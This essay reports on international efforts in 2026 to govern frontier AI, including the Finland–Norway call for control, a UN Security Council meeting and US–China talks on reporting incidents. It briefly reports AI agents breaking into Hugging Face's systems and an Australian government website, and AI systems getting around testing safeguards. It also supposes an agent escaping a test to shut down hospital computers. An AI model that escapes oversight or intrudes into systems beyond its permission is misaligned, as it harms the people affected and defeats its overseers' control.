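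China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and President Xi Jinping promoted it at that year's summit of APEC, a forum of Pacific economies. In July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai. China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, calls it the first intergovernmental organisation for AI. According to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, Xi presented it as part of a programme that includes help for the Global South and support for the UN's own process.

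The experts at the private meeting noted that the organisation had no Western signatories and few African ones. They described it as more about appearances than clear commitments, and some thought Chinese companies had done more for poorer countries by releasing open models than Chinese diplomats had. The organisation is only months old, so it is early to judge it, but signing its founding agreement does not seem to have required any government to test a model or restrict a use of AI.

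The United States launched its own partnership, Pax Silica, in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. Ten partners joined at a summit in Washington in June 2026, bringing the total to 24. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. Pax Silica's founding declaration is not binding, and several of the experts questioned what the partnership offered its members.

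Some governments have avoided choosing a side. Germany, the Netherlands and Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June, and three months later their leaders signed a declaration in favor of much more international oversight than the American government wanted.

### A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched that declaration on 21 September. Its text, which the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), refers to AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and broken into real systems. The signatories want AI to remain "under human direction, oversight and control", and they make three requests:

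1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

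News reports put the number of countries at 20, 21 or 22. The Finnish president's office counts 22 leaders from 20 countries. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. The other countries are Norway, Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Singapore, Spain, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

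Only eight of the EU's 27 member states are on the list of signatories, and no Latin American country is. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed by the following day. The companies with the strongest models are American, so the leaders who signed were mostly asking for limits on other countries' firms.

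Stubb told Politico that he hoped the United States and China would eventually join and that some safeguards would serve both countries' interests. He personally preferred a new UN institution similar to the IAEA, but he and Støre left its form open to avoid losing governments wary of the UN. InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) reported that they also chose not to ask for a pause or slowdown. Støre thought that smaller forums such as the G7 and G20 could focus the discussion better than the UN.

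These choices made the Call easier to sign but postponed the hard questions. The Call is not binding, does not create an agency, and does not set the thresholds that would trigger a meeting, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reported. The leaders also asked companies for mandatory testing, although only governments can make testing mandatory.

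The German campaign group AlgorithmWatch thought the leaders had chosen the wrong remedy. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, said governments were losing control of companies, not of a technology, and that a worldwide agreement would take years while the companies carried on. He wanted the EU and the United States to enforce existing European law and hacking laws now, with prison sentences or fines in the billions, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. This is a good argument for enforcing those laws during negotiations, but enforcement helps less with a developer in a country whose government does not want to prosecute.

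### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

Two days after the Call, France used its turn as UN Security Council president to hold a meeting on frontier AI. The Council had discussed AI before, but had never focused specifically on the dangers of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control. France justified the subject by arguing that AI makes it easier to obtain knowledge of hacking, biology and chemistry that has both peaceful and harmful uses.

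Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the Council that AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole if people managed it poorly. He asked governments for narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted ways for states to assess frontier models and verify commitments, common testing standards, and a system for reporting serious incidents. OpenAI's Sam Altman called for shared standards for measuring capabilities and secure channels for governments and technical experts to warn one another, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

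The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic both said that their companies would slow down if they saw a threat. Yet ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reported that both companies had released new models in the week since their leaders first called for a slower pace. Altman denied that competition forced companies into rash decisions. The releases do not show that either model was unsafe, but they suggest that governments should not rely on voluntary restraint alone.

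OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems, but the company's head, Clément Delangue, was most worried about unequal access to powerful AI, both between attackers and defenders and between a few countries and the rest. He warned against fear-based stories about AI and wanted companies to share full records of what their agents do.

Speaking for the United States, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios rejected new global governance structures and said that AI's rapid progress was no reason to pause its development. British Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband drew the opposite conclusion from the companies' warnings, saying that governments could not leave it to companies to prevent disaster. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, Russia's deputy ambassador, Alexander Repkin, also wanted humans to stay in control of AI but said that each state should choose its own controls,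 and that any dialogue should be between governments and work by consensus.

The Security Council can bind every state, so a resolution on frontier AI could in theory take the place of a treaty. But the United States, Russia and China each have a veto, and a resolution limiting development is unlikely to pass, given the American and Russian statements.

### Talks between the United States and China

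The day after the Council meeting, President Trump received Xi at the White House. Senior officials from the two countries had met on 20 September and promised further talks on AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Reuters' *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks* reported that they had also discussed a notification system for AI incidents serious enough to be a matter of national security. After the White House meeting, Xi said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. By early October, the Center on International Cooperation was describing a narrow deal between the two governments on AI incidents.

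Such a channel could be valuable in a crisis. Suppose an AI agent escaped from a test in California and began to shut down computers in Chinese hospitals. Chinese officials would have to decide quickly whether they were facing an accident or an attack. If American officials called to identify the agent and explain how to stop it, they might prevent retaliation. Within months of the Chernobyl disaster, states agreed on a similar duty to warn their neighbours.

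But a notification system does not prevent accidents, and it works only if the government that should give the warning knows what has happened. On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told reporters that an OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government website in June, about three months earlier. A warning system between governments therefore needs a rule requiring companies to report incidents promptly to their own government. The American and Chinese governments might also disagree about which incidents are serious enough to require a warning.

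The two governments' next opportunity to talk was the APEC meeting that China hosted in Shenzhen on 19 November. That week, American delegates in Geneva still refused to commit to a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, so the contact between Trump and Xi had not yet changed the American position on multilateral rules.

### The reasons each side gives

The American government's case starts from democratic accountability. Kratsios told the Council that Americans' elected representatives would regulate AI for Americans, and that other countries should do the same for their own people. Voters cannot remove the officials of a global regulator. He also argued that governments cannot govern a technology they do not understand, and that international bodies should share good practice so that each country can build its own expertise (The Indian Express, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems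 grow more powerful*). At a summit in New Delhi in February, he had said that bureaucracy and centralised control would hold back AI adoption (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026).

The administration does exercise some oversight of AI. An executive order that Trump signed in June 2026 created a classified process for identifying "covered frontier models" and asks developers to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to them before release. It rules out compulsory licensing. Trump also promised the General Assembly that the United States would keep its lead over China and said that whoever won superintelligence would win, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*.

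The argument from accountability is reasonable for harms that stay inside the United States but weak for harms that cross its borders, since Australians whose government website an American agent entered have no vote in American elections. Altman drew the opposite conclusion from the same principle, telling the Council that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone and that accountable governments would have to cooperate.

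China's government wants development and security to have equal weight and the UN to be the main forum for AI rules, with a stronger voice for developing countries. Fu Cong told the Council that every country had the right to choose its own AI technology. He accused unnamed major powers of seeking "digital hegemony" and of forming cliques that make others take sides, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. He also called for emergency response mechanisms and for humans always to make the final decision in military uses of AI.

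Openness helps China commercially, because Chinese companies offer open models that are often cheaper than American ones. It can also help with safety. Delangue told the Council that Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents, because comparable American tools had more restrictions. It is less clear how seriously the Chinese leadership takes catastrophic risk. The experts at the July meeting observed that Chinese AI law uses the same categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk as international safety reports. They disagreed about whether Chinese policymakers would act on the worst risks before seeing clear evidence of human-level AI.

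The EU already has binding rules, so common international standards would let it ask other countries for something close to what it requires of its own companies. Its members do not all follow the same strategy. France convened the Council meeting, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age, but France did not sign the Call. President Macron also wants countries to build an open-source frontier model together so that nobody becomes "the vassal of one of the great powers", according to *AI risks, Iran war to take center stage at UN* in The New Indian Express.

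The Call's smaller signatories have more practical reasons. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong of Singapore said his country wanted to use AI to benefit its people, but that the risks cross borders, so safeguards need international cooperation. A small state cannot inspect a model that a company trains abroad. If an international body inspected such models, Singapore would gain information it has few other ways to get.

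India has considerable ambitions in AI but no company at the frontier. It hosted the New Delhi summit in February under the title "AI Impact", whereas Britain had called the first summit in the series, in 2023, a summit on AI safety. India's reasons for not joining the Call can best be inferred from its caution in the autonomous weapons talks and its old complaint about the NPT. Strict rules adopted before Indian companies catch up could preserve the present order.

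Many developing countries have a more basic worry about whether they will have access to AI. About 2.2 billion people are still offline, and the United States and China hold most of the computing power for AI. To a health minister whose hospitals have no reliable internet, a model escaping its developers may seem a more distant problem than her country never being able to afford one. The governments' ranking in the Geneva submissions is consistent with this, though it may partly reflect who would receive the help.

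These governments fear exclusion, but they also worry about AI's dangers. Kenya and South Africa signed the Call, which asks for oversight that doesn't widen the gap between countries in access to AI. Liberia's ambassador, Lewis Brown, warned an audience during General Assembly week that hesitation could lead to "tomorrow's catastrophe", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Access to American models can also depend on decisions in Washington. After the US government put a hold on the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model, many members of Pax Silica wanted reassurance that they could still use American frontier models.

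### Values, interests and facts

Governments hold these positions because they have different values and rival interests, and because they disagree about the facts. An argument that helps with one of these obstacles may do nothing for the others, though commentators often merge all three into a single contest between "safety" and "innovation".

Political stability is one issue on which China and the United States disagree because their values differ. In a 13 September article, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for tighter control of AI to protect the country's political security and guard against disinformation from "hostile forces", according to Tiền Phong's *Hội đồng Bảo an Liên Hợp Quốc sắp họp về AI*. When the Security Council first discussed AI, in 2023, the American representative warned against using it to censor or repress people. Better measurement would not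 bring the two governments closer, because they disagree about whether political criticism is a harm.

Rival interests are clearest in the market for chips. Amodei and other Western executives have urged the American government to restrict sales of powerful AI chips to China. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that threat narratives and malicious competition make it harder for countries to cooperate on governing AI. An American official and a Chinese official might want the same future for humanity, yet each might prefer that their own country lead the way there. Any limit on frontier training would also affect the two countries differently, either reducing the American lead or keeping China in second place, depending on where negotiators set it.

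The main factual dispute is over how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, and neither side can yet prove the other wrong. In September Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill the human race by the end of the decade at more than 10 percent. Trump called such warnings a hoax and told the General Assembly that the people behind them had made similar predictions about global warming. In 2025 Kratsios called existential risk an "ideological fixation", according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*.

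These disputes affect one another. A government that wants to keep its lead has a motive to doubt the warnings, and a company that warns of disaster may hope for rules that its smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. Even so, it helps to identify which dispute is blocking agreement in each case. The UN panel could narrow the dispute over facts, but its reports would not give the United States a reason to trust Chinese compliance. Governments would need verification for that. Neither the panel nor verification would settle what a chatbot may say about a ruling party, and the best a treaty can probably do is leave that to national law.

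The incident channel avoids all three obstacles. Trump can dismiss talk of extinction and still want a warning if a runaway Chinese AI agent is about to enter an American power grid. The two governments don't have to agree about free speech, and neither loses its place in the AI race by warning the other.

### Whether narrow tiers avoid the dispute over values

Supporters of narrow tiers argue that a treaty should cover only catastrophes that every government fears, above all biological weapons and loss of control over AI. Such a treaty would need little agreement on values, because no government wants an engineered pandemic. Amodei's proposal to the Council follows this reasoning.

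The argument is strongest for biological weapons. Nearly every state has already promised not to develop them. In his 2025 speech to the General Assembly, Trump himself proposed using AI to help check that states keep that promise. A tier for models that can help make a pathogen would extend an existing prohibition to a new tool.

Loss of control is more complicated because the phrase can mean different things. Xi, the signatories of the Call, the Russian delegate and the heads of the companies all say that humans must stay in control. They agree if the danger is a model that escapes its operators and copies itself across the internet, but they may not agree about which humans should be in control. Chen wants more state supervision, while Delangue wants open tools that spread control widely. Bengio told the Council that concentration of power was one of three major threats, along with catastrophic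 misuse and loss of control. Because one-party states concentrate power deliberately, a tier for that threat would need a good deal of agreement on values.

Values also return when negotiators decide how much a government should give up to avoid a shared danger. Some invented figures show how this works. Suppose a one-year halt to the largest training runs would cost the world $1 trillion in lost growth, and that an AI catastrophe would kill all eight billion people. The cost of the halt for each life it saves, on average, depends on how far it lowers the risk:

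| Reduction in the risk of catastrophe | Expected deaths avoided | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | 8 million | $125,000 |
| 0.01 percentage points | 800,000 | $1.25 million |
| 0.001 percentage points | 80,000 | $12.5 million |

A rich country might be willing to spend up to $10 million to save a life, while a poorer one might stop at $500,000 because growth also pays for its clinics and schools. Both governments would accept the halt if they believed the top row and refuse it if they believed the bottom row. Their different priorities lead to different decisions only in the middle row, where the rich country accepts and the poorer one refuses. But if one government believes the top row and the other believes the bottom one, they will disagree even with identical priorities.

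The calculation leaves out national interests, which would matter as soon as the countries had to divide the trillion dollars. If the United States bore most of the cost and doubted that China would really stop, it could refuse the halt even if it accepted the figures in the top row.

The claim about narrow tiers is therefore largely right. Limiting a treaty to shared catastrophes removes most of the disagreement over values, but it does not settle whether catastrophe is likely or who would lose by preparing for it, and the sharpest exchanges of September 2026 were about those questions. Light duties, such as sharing test methods or reporting incidents, are easier to agree on than a halt because even a government that holds the view in the bottom row of the table could accept them.

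A narrow treaty would also leave out the computing power, training and access to models that most governments said they wanted first, though it would give countries with no frontier developer some protection. The ozone treaty addressed a similar problem with a fund that helped poorer countries pay for compliance. An AI treaty could offer shared access to evaluation, as the Call proposes, but this may not satisfy a government that wants data centres.

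### What remains undecided

Britain holds the presidency of the G20 group of the largest economies in 2027. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use the presidency to broker a global agreement on AI, and Miliband told the Security Council that Britain would work towards a single set of global principles and standards, covering transparency and safe development, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Their stated plans leave open whether the agreement would be binding, whether it would set thresholds, and who would check compliance.

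Britain has some advantages as a broker. It founded the first national AI security institute, which works closely with the American government and the leading companies. Not joining the Call may have helped preserve those relationships, although the government has not rejected the Call's aims. On 12 November it agreed on a joint statement with Norway, one of the Call's two initiators, that covers cooperation on AI security and international governance (Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

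The G20 includes the United States, China and India, none of which signed the Call. But it works by consensus and normally produces declarations rather than treaties, so any text the American government accepts there may be closer to shared testing methods than to an international inspectorate. Many of the poorest countries are not members, and they would probably ask the UN dialogue to consider the result when it meets in May.

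On 9 November, governments, researchers and large AI companies also pledged in Paris to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents, according to Teige (2026), in *Finland's AI Safety Push*. The Call is still open for signature. The UN panel will publish another report before the dialogue's second session. António Guterres, who has pushed for global rules on AI for years, leaves office as Secretary-General at the end of December, and the UN's role will depend partly on his successor.
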